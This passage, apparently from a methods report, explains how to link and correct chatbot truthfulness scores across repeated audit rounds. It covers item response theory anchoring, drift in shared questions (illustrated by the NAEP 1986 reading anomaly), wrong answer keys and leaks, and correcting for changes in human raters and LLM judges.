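C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Few models had scores on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, but chains of overlapping benchmarks connected them. To keep the overlap strong, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has two free constants, which they fixed by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index fixes them with two models instead. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

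On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The fitted curves predicted the actual scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But the method was much less reliable at detecting a change in the trend. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with steady progress, their procedure wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

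Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) faced a problem very like an auditor's in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They needed to measure the quality of each model on one scale from 2024 to 2026, but the index they used, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis builds from several tests, had changed repeatedly. They counted three named versions and at least five further changes made without a new name. When they compared the same models before and after a change, the typical score fell to between 56% and 88% of its earlier value. A plot of the published scores would therefore have shown sudden, sharp drops even though the models had not changed.

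Their simpler remedy was chain-linking, which models each published score as

ln(index) = model effect + date effect

A change in how the index is built shifts all models' scores on that date, so the date effect captures it and the model effects remain comparable. If a model's score drops from 60 to 40 when the index changes, a new model that scores 50 afterwards counts as 75 on the old scale (50 × 60/40).

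Zhang and colleagues' main method was to calibrate the underlying benchmark scores jointly, treating each new version of a benchmark as a new item. GPT-4o of May 2024 had scores on 17 items from 2024 to 2026, which helped connect the early tests to the late ones. They set its capability to zero. This method and their other one ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Both assume that a model does not change after release, so they counted any product name that pointed to updated weights as a separate model. An audit that tracks "ChatGPT" across rounds violates this assumption whenever the developer updates the model behind it.

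### Keeping the old scale fixed

In a repeated audit, joint calibration changes the estimates for all earlier rounds whenever a new round is added, so an organisation would have to revise its published results every few months. Fixed-parameter calibration prevents this because the analyst keeps either the old difficulties or the abilities of the reference systems fixed and estimates only what is new. The worked example did this on a small scale, holding the old system's ability at 1.52 to find the difficulty of the new set.

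Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, compared the two approaches on benchmarks that grow over time. They added datasets one by one, six for a general leaderboard with 395 models and 57 for MMLU with 428 models. From each dataset they kept up to 200 representative anchor questions, whose parameters then stayed fixed. They used each model's answers to the anchors alone to predict its score on the full dataset.

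With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The predicted leaderboard ranking correlated with the true one at 0.94 for both fixed and joint calibration, and at 0.91 for a plain average over 100 random questions. Holding the old parameters fixed therefore barely reduced accuracy. The elaborate methods helped most with few anchors, and with 100 per MMLU subject a random sample did just as well. Errors also did not build up as more datasets were added to the chain, but the study had large pools of reference models.

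Linking errors can build up when the pool is small. If each round is linked only to the one before, and each link has an independent error of 0.22 logits, ten links have a combined error of about 0.7 logits. A reference system that takes part in every round avoids this buildup because it links the first round directly to the last.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, also tried fixed calibration, with newly written questions and only nine reference models. They built Rasch scales for four kinds of behaviour. The one closest to truthfulness is resistance to sycophancy, or whether a model stands by the facts when a user disputes them. They put each question to each model 40 times and kept the questions that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 416 anchors for sycophancy.

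To see how much the scale depended on the choice of models, Wang and colleagues left out each of the nine in turn. Half of the shifts in the sycophancy anchors' difficulties were below 0.09 logits, but the largest 5% were above 0.5. The omitted model's estimated ability changed by at most 0.08 logits when the difficulties were estimated without its answers. Individual questions' difficulties can therefore be quite unstable even when the average over hundreds of them is stable. Across the four scales, the shifts in difficulty were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right, so some questions really were harder for some models than for others.

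They then tested five models from other developers. When a model was outside the range of the original nine, they used a search procedure to generate about 50 new questions that the model passed roughly half the time. The nine reference models answered these questions too, which put the questions on the existing scale. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was above the whole reference group on sycophancy. Its estimated ability was 3.13 on the full set of anchors but only 1.78 on a short adaptive test. With the new questions added, the estimates were 2.96 and 2.35. These two estimates still differ by 0.6, but their stated standard errors were only 0.02 and 0.04 because they were calculated as if the question difficulties were known. An auditor who links a much better chatbot to a group of old ones should expect this kind of uncertainty, which the usual formulas leave out.

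Fixing the old parameters also preserves any mistakes in them. To measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used ten benchmarks as anchors for a scale of 782 models. Zhu found signs that six of the ten worked differently for newer models, and rebuilt the scale without those six. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed, and the estimated fall in price went from 59% a year to 32%. This change in the estimate was smaller, and could have been due to chance, under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance.

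A high rank correlation is the usual evidence that a link between question sets works. *Messier* (2026), for example, compares its Rasch scale with Epoch's by rank only, because the two use different mixes of benchmarks. But an audit's claim that chatbots got worse by some amount is about distances on the scale, which rank correlation doesn't measure. Two ways of linking the rounds could agree on which chatbot is best and still disagree on whether the average fell.

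### Choosing the reference systems

Habba and colleagues found that results on the general leaderboard were unstable with 25 reference models and reliable with about 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough. NewsGuard's panel is far too small to estimate a separate difficulty and discrimination for each question. Estimating a single shift in difficulty for the whole set takes far less data, but it assumes that the new questions are harder for the reference systems by the same amount as for other systems.

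Each reference system will depart from this somewhat. Suppose these departures have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. One reference system then gives the link an error of 0.5, more than twice the gain in the worked example, however many questions it answers. With n reference systems whose departures have a correlation of ρ, the error is

0.5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Nine unrelated systems reduce it to 0.17. If ρ is 0.5, nine reduce it only to 0.37, and adding more could not bring it below 0.35. Systems from one developer, or built on the same pre-trained model, probably have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used nine models, including three from the Qwen family, three from Gemma and two from Mistral. Four reference systems from four developers may well be more useful than nine like these.

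Comparing the old and new systems directly on the new questions is less prone to error, because it needs no estimate of how much harder those questions are. But it can still go wrong if truthfulness is several traits. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Suppose that, in an audit, the old system's developer had concentrated on health hoaxes and the new questions are mostly about war. Those questions will look harder than they are for most systems, and the new system will look like an improvement even if it is worse on health.

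Linking the rounds separately for each topic would reveal this if each topic had enough claims. Habba and colleagues used a model that estimates several abilities for each system instead of one, but it needs even more data. With only ten chatbots, it is more practical to keep the mix of topics similar and choose reference systems with different strengths.

### Scores near 0 or 100%

A reference system is most informative when it fails a substantial share of the prompts in both question sets. One more success raises the logit of its success rate by 0.13 if it avoids falsehoods on 15 of 30 prompts, but by 0.73 if it does so on 28. At 30 of 30, the logit is infinite. Perplexity debunked every claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 round, so it would make a poor link to later rounds, because nobody can tell whether it barely managed this or could have handled harder claims.

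Analysts often lower perfect scores slightly. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 99.5% as 99.5%, which is 5.3 logits, while Zhu uses 99.9%, which is 6.9 logits. The difference between these conventions is larger than any plausible change between two rounds. Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem with low scores. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. An auditor could avoid these extremes by picking reference systems that scored between about 20% and 80%, with some better than the new system and some worse.

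### Old systems and new events

A model trained in 2024 has no training data about a war that began in 2025. Without web search, its answers about the war depend on how it responds to questions about unfamiliar events, which can skew the link between the old and new question sets in either direction. The new questions look very hard if the model repeats the false premise of a leading question, but easy if it declines to answer, because declining avoids a falsehood.

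In the worked example, the old system scored 60% on the new questions and the new system did 0.21 logits better. If the old system had run without search and answered as if most of the hoaxes were true, it might have scored 45%, and the new system's lead would have grown to 0.82 logits. If the old system had declined most of the questions and scored 80%, the new system would have appeared 0.77 logits worse. The new system's answers are the same in all three cases. Scoring refusals separately would expose the problem with declined questions but not the one caused by running without search.

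Adding more reference systems would not help if all of them were trained before the events the questions cover. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that estimated difficulties depend on which systems took the test and may all change with a different population. Difficulties estimated from offline models from 2024 may have little to do with how hard the same questions are for a chatbot that reads current news.

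Giving the old and new models the same search tool on the same day removes most of this disadvantage. Both can then find out about the war, so the comparison measures how well each judges what it finds. But a search tool makes the old system a less constant reference. If it first took the old questions with a worse tool or none, better search would have offset part of the increase in difficulty when its score fell from 82% to 60%. The 1.11 logits would then be too low and the predicted 85% unreliable. The lead of 0.21 on the new questions would still be a fair comparison of the two models with that tool, but it would not include any gain or loss from the new product's own search, which is part of what its users get.

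## Checking that shared questions still measure the same thing

In 1986, reading scores in the main US survey of schoolchildren, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), fell so steeply that NAEP's own staff didn't believe them. NAEP tests a national sample of about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that scores had fallen substantially since 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly for 13-year-olds. The 17-year-olds seemed to have lost about two years' worth of progress. If the drop had been real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem", NAEP's executive director said in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). Other test publishers and the states had not seen a similar drop.

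The 1986 NAEP test reused questions from 1984, just as an audit reuses anchor questions to link its rounds. The questions kept their wording but appeared in a different setting. Zwick (1992) attributes the drop in scores partly to changes in question order. *Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, adds changes in the surrounding material and in time pressure. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that a government panel also found that pupils had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. One panelist, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the decline was real and blamed a shift away from phonics.

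Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but concluded that nobody could estimate the effect of the other changes from the existing data. In 1988 NAEP therefore ran an experiment in which it gave the 1984 test to one sample of pupils and the 1986 test to another. Both samples came from the same population in the same year, so any difference in their results had to come from the tests.

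Giving both tests in the same year helps separate a change in the test from a change in the pupils. In an invented example, pupils averaged 290 on the 1984 test in 1984 and 278 on the 1986 test in 1986. In 1988, they averaged 290 on the 1984 test and 281 on the 1986 test, a gap of 9 points. If the gap was the same in 1986, the change of test accounts for 9 of the 12 points lost between 1984 and 1986, and a change in the pupils accounts for the other 3.

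*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the actual results and ends with the lesson now associated with Albert Beaton, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The rest of the apparent drop probably came from asking old questions in a new context. Chall was therefore right that reading had declined, but wrong about how much.

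NAEP has since kept a separate long-term trend test that uses the same booklets and procedures each time. When it had to modernise that test, it ran the old and new procedures side by side in 2003–04. The results differed by only a few points, as Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*.

Chatbots' answers also depend on the instructions and settings used with a question. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, found that one placeholder character in the instructions moved a model from the bottom of the ranking to the top, raising its score from 58.2% to 83.9% on the same questions. Doubling another model's allowance for reasoning raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points but changed which questions it failed. An auditor who reuses a question should therefore also keep the same instructions and settings, and still open a new chat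 for each prompt.

### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Measurement invariance comes in levels, and a comparison of averages needs one of the stricter ones. The usual definitions assume a test with several parts, such as a score for each topic, and a linear model for each part:

expected score = τ + λθ

Here θ is the system's truthfulness. The loading λ is how many points each additional unit of truthfulness adds to the score, and the intercept τ is the expected score when θ is zero.

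| Level | What stays the same between rounds | What an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which parts of the test reflect which trait | No scores yet |
| Same loadings (metric) | The structure and every λ | The size of the gaps between systems |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | The structure, every λ and every τ | Average truthfulness in the two rounds |

If the loadings are equal, the change in the average score on one part is

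(τ₂ − τ₁) + λ(mean θ₂ − mean θ₁)

The intercepts must also be equal for the average to reflect only truthfulness. Suppose the later round's hoaxes are more convincing and lower every chatbot's score by 8 points. The average then falls by 8 points even though the chatbots are just as truthful, and the gaps between them stay the same.

In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen recounts the British statistician Harvey Goldstein's 1983 argument that if some questions get easier over the years and others harder, testers would do better to follow relative results, such as the gap between boys and girls in science. An auditor could likewise report that one chatbot had fallen behind another, which doesn't require equal intercepts. A headline that AI got worse does require them, because it is a claim about the average.

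For right-or-wrong questions, the two-parameter model plays the same role. The logit of the chance of avoiding a falsehood is a(θ − b), so the discrimination a acts as the loading and −ab as the intercept. A question is biased between rounds if systems of equal ability have different chances of avoiding a falsehood on it in different rounds. Testers call this differential item functioning when they compare groups of people, and item parameter drift when they compare dates.

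Suppose a hoax has a difficulty of 0.5 logits when it is new and −1 after fact-checkers debunk it. A system with an ability of 1 avoids the falsehood 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. A question is biased if its pass rate changes like this for systems of the same ability. A change in the overall pass rate is not enough to show bias, since that rate also changes when the systems do.

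### How far difficulty carries over

Translating questions is one way to test how stable these parameters are for AI systems. *The Masked Advantage* assumes that a question keeps its difficulty in translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested that assumption with 102 models on maths problems in 11 languages and 103 models on exam questions in seven. They estimated the parameters separately for each language and compared the results using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the questions fall in the same order in every language and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

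For difficulty, W was 0.54 on the maths problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 across six exam subjects. For discrimination, it was only 0.19 on the maths problems and between 0.13 and 0.32 on the exams. Agreement on difficulty also varied widely between pairs of languages. The rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some maths problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across almost the whole range.

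Dhar and colleagues trace the instability to particular questions, which is a good reason to check anchors one by one. The weak results for discrimination are also a reason to prefer the simpler Rasch model. When they selected half of the exam questions by difficulty alone, in the median case that half ranked the models left out of the fit exactly as the full set did. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 when they also used discrimination and guessing.

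But W compares only how the questions rank by difficulty. If every question were one logit harder in Telugu, the average score would fall but W would not change. Comparing averages requires equal intercepts, and even a W of 1 would not show that they are equal.

### Stale, leaked and mistaken questions

Testers have known for decades that news coverage can change how hard a question is. Kolen gives an example from Rebecca Zwick, who helped investigate the reading anomaly. NAEP used the same science question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because the media had covered acid rain and not because pupils knew more science. A shared question about a hoax can become easier in the same way once fact-checkers have debunked it. Questions can also become harder as their content becomes outdated.

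Leaks make questions easier too. According to *Environment for Embedding*, a chapter on US school testing, the owners of a shared national test must replace its questions every year if even one state publishes them. But auditors have good reason to publish questions, because readers can then check the scoring. NAEP's early maths tests offer a compromise. According to Haertel, NAEP released about half of the questions after the first test and reused the rest, then released about a third after the second. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues recommended counting a new question towards a long-term trend only after it has appeared in two consecutive tests.

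An anchor can also have the wrong answer key, either from the start or because the facts have changed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. They added a ceiling d to the usual curve:

P(match with the key) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As a model's ability rises, its chance of matching the answer key approaches d. The method fits each question once with d set to 1, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with d set to 0, so that they match it less often. If d = 0 fits better, the key is suspect. Among the 200 most suspect questions, 95% had wrong keys. Of all the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

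These percentages may be somewhat too high. The method looks for questions on which strong models disagree with the answer key, and GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. A mistake shared by strong models could therefore lead the method to flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 to count that flag as a success.

An anchor with an outdated key should show the same pattern, because the best-informed chatbots would fail it most often. An auditor with ten chatbots can't fit four parameters per question, but a much simpler check did almost as well. It ranked questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys.

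Wrong answer keys can also help detect leaks. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think the model either saw benchmark data by accident or was tuned too closely to public benchmarks, and its answers alone can't show which. An auditor could keep a few questions whose published keys are known to be wrong, because a system that reproduces those errors has probably learned the key.

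### Screening ten anchors

Screening looks for anchors whose results changed much more, or much less, than those of the rest. If every anchor still works as it did, each should show the same gain in logits, apart from noise, because the gain reflects only the systems. The auditor can proceed in four steps:

1. Calculate the gain on each anchor, meaning the logit of the systems' pass rate in the new round minus the logit in the old one.
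2. Take the median gain as a provisional estimate of the real change, and flag anchors that lie further from it than a cutoff set in advance.
3. Look for a reason for each flag, such as a debunk, a leak or an outdated key, and refit the link without the flagged anchors. Repeat the check, since one bad anchor can hide another.
4. Publish the results with and without the flagged anchors.

Suppose eight of ten anchors show a gain of 0.1 logits, and the other two show a gain of 1.5 because fact-checkers published debunks between the rounds. The mean gain is (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.5)/10 = 0.38 with all ten anchors and 0.10 without those two. If the false-claim rate on the anchors was 35% in the old round, a gain of 0.38 would lower it to 27%, and a gain of 0.10 would lower it only to 33%.

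The error would also spread to the rest of the audit. If the auditor uses all ten anchors to link the rounds, the ability estimates for the new systems will be 0.28 logits too high. The difficulty estimates for all the new questions will be too high by the same amount, because the auditor infers them from those abilities.

The second step uses the median because bad anchors pull the mean towards themselves. Measured from the mean of 0.38, the two debunked anchors are off by 1.12 and the eight sound ones by 0.28, so a strict cutoff could flag all ten. If the auditor leaves out one anchor at a time, the mean ranges only from 0.26 to 0.41, because at least one debunked anchor always remains. The auditor has to leave out pairs to find the 0.10.

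An unusual gain may be real progress. If a developer worked on health hoaxes, for example, two anchors about health may show large gains, and dropping them would hide the improvement. The auditor should therefore look for the cause of a flagged gain before deleting the anchor. Deletion can also unbalance the topics. Kolen says shared questions should represent the content of the whole test, which they can't do if the auditor has removed every anchor about war.

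Both results are worth publishing because they measure different things. The 0.38 figure is how much better the chatbots now handle these ten hoaxes with help from today's web. The 0.10 figure is a better estimate of how much the chatbots themselves improved, provided the other eight anchors are sound.

### When all the anchors move together

Screening compares anchors only with one another, so if all ten had gained 0.5 logits, none would stand out. The chatbots might have improved by 0.5 logits, or every anchor might have become 0.5 logits easier. Under the Rasch model, both explanations predict exactly the same data, so more anchors, more chatbots or a better statistical test would not help tell them apart.

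Screening can even remove the wrong questions. Suppose debunks had raised eight of the anchors by 1.5 while the other two still showed the real gain of 0.1. The median would be 1.5, so the two sound anchors would look like outliers, and dropping them would raise the estimate from 1.22 to 1.5. This could realistically happen in a hoax audit because fact-checkers eventually debunk most well-known hoaxes. NAEP excludes questions whose parameters have changed a lot, but Kolen warns that separating changes in the pupils from changes in the questions can still be difficult.

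A recent benchmark shows how quickly scores on a fixed set of questions can change. Huang and colleagues wrote 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. Those seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the remaining questions. Scores stayed within this range, which was the intended one, for about six weeks. Of the 108 models now on the public leaderboard, 22 score above 74.6%, and the best scores 91.6%.

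The newer models may know more about Taiwan, or they may have trained on the questions or on the openly licensed articles behind them. Some evidence supports real ability. When Huang and colleagues selected questions without using the strongest of the seven models, that model scored 75.4% on them, while the other six averaged 54.7%. A model stronger than the original group should therefore exceed the range without any leak. But the models in that experiment predate the questions, so it can't rule out a leak to later models. Either way, if an auditor repeats a test every three months, anchors of medium difficulty could become too easy to be useful by the next round.

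Evidence from outside the anchors can separate drift from real change, but each kind covers only some of the possible causes.

| Outside evidence | Cause it can detect | Cause it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished questions about the same hoaxes | Developers trained on the published questions | New debunks, which help with both sets |
| An unchanged reference system with live search | New debunks and other changes on the web | Leaks into newer systems' training data |
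| Search results stored with their dates | Debunks that appeared between the rounds | Debunks that a newer system learned in training |

The auditor can write two versions of each anchor question at the start and publish only one. If the new systems gain 0.5 logits on the published versions and 0.2 on the unpublished ones, leaked questions probably account for the 0.3 difference. Developers must not see the unpublished versions, which is difficult to ensure if the auditor submits them to the developers' own products.

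A reference system gives the auditor the same test-taker on both dates. NAEP can only approximate this with random samples of pupils, yet it prefers that method to shared questions for linking its scales when suitable samples are available. If a chatbot's new version gains 0.5 logits on the anchors, and an old model with the same search tool gains 0.4 between the same two dates, the estimated real improvement is only 0.1 logits. This assumes that both benefit equally from new debunks. A reference system without search would show no gain, whatever had changed on the web.

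Stored search results show whether a debunk was available when the auditor first asked the question. They also let the auditor give the new version the pages it would have found before the debunk. The new version may still know the answer from its training data, so this works best for hoaxes exposed only after its training ended.

Shared questions can support a claim of decline better than a claim of improvement. Debunks and leaks make these questions easier, so they can't explain a drop in scores and may even hide part of it. The main kinds of drift that can lower scores are outdated answer keys, questions whose content has dated, and old hoaxes that have started to spread again. All three leave traces that an auditor can look for.

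### Ten chatbots instead of thousands of pupils

Psychometricians developed invariance tests for large samples of people. A reasonable objection is that these tests will detect almost nothing with ten chatbots, or even a few dozen related models, so passing such a test means very little.

The arithmetic supports this objection. With ten chatbots and three prompts per hoax, each anchor has 30 responses per round. In the worked example, a debunked anchor gains 1.4 logits more than the others. If its pass rate was 65% in the first round, the standard error of its gain is about 0.7 logits, even if all the responses are independent. The excess is then about 2 standard errors, but a test of ten anchors at an overall 5% level needs about 2.8, so the screen would probably miss a large, real shift. An anchor with a 65% pass rate in both rounds could still have moved by about one logit either way.

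Adding models helps only if they differ from one another. If their individual departures on a question have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect formula makes ten models equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and forty to only about 3.1. To limit this overlap, Land and Bikel chose models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. That removes near-duplicates, but it still left a pair at 0.78, and an auditor with a panel of ten chatbots can drop only a few.

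Auditors have an advantage over exam boards because they can ask a chatbot the same question many times. In the example, collecting about 100 responses per anchor in each round, instead of 30, would give the screen a four-in-five chance of catching a given debunked anchor. The result would hold for this panel, but not necessarily for chatbots in general.

With a small panel, an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of a significant shift as proof of invariance. It is more informative to publish each anchor's shift with its interval and calculate how much drift would overturn the conclusion. If the anchors show a decline of 0.9 logits, the systems could be unchanged only if the anchors had become 0.9 logits harder on average, which is a large drift in an unlikely direction. A gain of 0.1 logits is much more fragile, since a single anchor that became one logit easier would produce it.

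## Detecting and correcting changes in the raters

A change in the people or AI models that score the answers can change the reported false-claim rate, even if the questions, the news and the chatbots' answers stay the same. Suppose 25% of answers are false in each of two rounds. The first round's rater catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, so the reported rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 2% = 21.5%. The second round's rater catches 95% and wrongly flags 10%, so the reported rate rises almost 10 points, to 31.3%.

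Most of this rise comes from raters wrongly flagging more sound answers, which adds 6 points. Catching more of the false answers adds only 3.75, because three in four answers are sound. An auditor who checks only whether raters miss false answers will overlook the larger effect.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the auditor knows both error rates, a little algebra recovers the true rate. Let T be the true false-claim rate, R the reported one, c the share of false answers the rater catches, and f the share of sound answers the rater wrongly flags. Then

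R = cT + f(1 − T)

and solving for T gives

T = (R − f)/(c − f)

This is (21.5 − 2)/(80 − 2) for the first rater and (31.25 − 10)/(95 − 10) for the second, both of which equal 25%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, language models that score the responses of AI systems.

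The correction requires accurate error rates, which the auditor has to estimate from answers that people have also labelled. If the auditor measures these rates only for the first rater and reuses them for the second, the corrected rate for the second round is (31.25 − 2)/(80 − 2) = 37.5%. The outdated error rates increase the spurious rise from 10 points to 12.5.

Even current error rates add noise. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is

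[R(1 − R)/n + T²·c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − T)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (c − f)²

where n is the number of answers scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of false and sound answers with human labels. With 300 answers per round and 50 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 4.0 points for the first rater and 5.0 for the second, compared with 2.4 and 2.7 before correction. The 95% interval for the change between rounds is about 12.5 points either way. The correction removes the spurious rise but leaves plenty of room for a real one, and answers that cluster by claim would widen the interval further.

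Adjusting how many sound and false answers are labelled helps a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the remaining labels on the kind with the larger uncertainty. For the second rater, that kind is sound answers, and labelling 80 sound and 20 false ones lowers the standard error from 5.0 to about 4.6 points.

The denominator, c − f, measures how well the rater separates false answers from sound ones. It is 0.78 and 0.85 for the two raters here. If it were 0.2, the formula would multiply every error in the numerator by five. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that c − f can also depend on which model's answers the judge is scoring. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a c − f of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one set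 of error rates to two models could therefore produce seriously misleading results. In one biology comparison, the corrected scores ranked the worse model ahead with high confidence.

An auditor should label some answers from every round, even if the rater stays the same. A rater may catch a falsehood that a chatbot states plainly but miss one that follows a caveat. If chatbots start to hedge more, the rater will catch a smaller share of their falsehoods, and the reported rate of falsehoods will fall.

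The auditor can also correct the score by taking the false-claim rate in a human-labelled sample and adding the judge's rate on all the answers minus its rate on that sample. Fiedler found this method steadier when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the sample differs in make-up from the other answers, but drawing a fresh random sample from each round avoids this.

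*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to GPT-5.4's classifications of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times and redrew both error rates each time. An auditor could resample whole claims in the same way. The study lists as a limitation that the error rates might vary across the pairs.

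### Why human raters drift

Human raters' scoring can change for ordinary reasons. A tired rater may stop after the first paragraph and miss a falsehood further down. New guidelines can change the scores for a whole category of answers at once, for example if a claim repeated with a caveat used to pass and now counts as false. When experienced raters leave, their successors may apply the same written rule more strictly.

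Raters also judge an answer by contrast with what they have just seen. A mildly misleading answer can look acceptable after a run of blatant propaganda and bad after a run of careful debunks. Raters who mostly see good answers may therefore tighten their standards, which could hide real progress.

Recording the date, rater and guideline version for every score makes changes in the raters easier to trace. Scoring answers in random order keeps rater fatigue and contrast with preceding answers from skewing one chatbot's scores in particular. Neither method measures how much the raters' standard has changed between rounds.

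Blind rescoring detects changes in the raters. The auditor mixes stored answers from an earlier round with the new ones, removes dates and product names, and has the raters score them all together. For example, if the mix includes 200 old answers, the raters might mark 20 as false that passed the first time and pass 6 that were first marked false, a net shift of 7 percentage points. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 about 1% of the time. With 100 old answers and a split of 10 to 3, the shift would be the same size, but chance would produce a split that uneven about 9% of the time.

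If the published rate had risen by 10 points, roughly 7 of them would be due to the raters. That estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the rise not due to the raters, estimated at 3 points, could easily be zero.

Blinding raters to an answer's age is harder for news than for essays, because an answer about last year's hoax reveals its age. Raters may also remember that the hoax was debunked. Giving them the fact sheet that the original raters used reduces this problem, but it doesn't make them forget what they have learned since.

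Double scoring, in which two people score the same answer independently, shows whether one rater is stricter than the other but doesn't detect a change they share. If new guidelines make both raters stricter, they may agree perfectly and still report a higher false-claim rate than last year's team would have for the same answers. To rule this out when comparing its two rounds, the BBC would have needed to include some first-round responses in the second round.

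### Adding severity to the Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, puts raters on the same scale as systems and questions. For a rater who marks each answer as either sound or false, it says

logit of P(rater marks the answer as sound) = ability − difficulty − severity

For a system one logit above a question's difficulty, increasing the rater's severity from 0 to 0.5 logits raises the share of answers marked false from 27% to 38%. After estimating each rater's severity, the analyst can subtract it to see what the scores would have been with the same rater throughout.

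The analyst can estimate how strict each rater is only if raters score some of the same answers. If a new team scores only new answers to new questions, lower scores could come from stricter raters, harder questions or weaker chatbots, and the analyst can't tell which. Answers scored by two raters allow comparisons between raters within a round, and old answers rescored by the new team allow comparisons between rounds, much as anchor questions allow comparisons between two question sets.

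A single severity figure describes a rater accurately only if the rater is equally strict, in logits, about everything. This is roughly true of the two raters in the opening example. The second rater is more likely than the first to flag an answer, by 1.6 logits for false answers and 1.7 for sound ones. On this scale, the second rater is stricter but no better at telling false answers from sound ones.

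Real raters are less uniform. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale set by human raters of hate speech. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person, and in a wider set of 33 models the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52). But the models weren't equally strict across the ten survey questions, and 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly from the model's general severity. Relative to that severity, the models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily and were more reluctant to call a comment dehumanising or violent. An AI judge in a truthfulness audit might likewise be strict about leading prompts and lenient about satire, in which case a change in the mix of prompts would change its average severity.

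### Three failures when a judge model changes

Organisations that use LLM judges replace them when newer versions come out, and people commonly assume that newer judges are harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on a fixed set of 348 machine-learning research proposals. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals and identified their defects. Three pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer version from the same family, scored the proposals with the same instructions. The researchers fixed the exact model files, so any change in the scores had to come from the judge.

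Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, on both a set of 48 selected proposals and a broader pool of 220. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the selected set but by only 0.11 on the pool, with an interval that included zero, so the direction of the change is uncertain. Mistral Small 3.2, which followed 3.1, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when prompted only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the clean ones, but these assessments no longer led to different scores.

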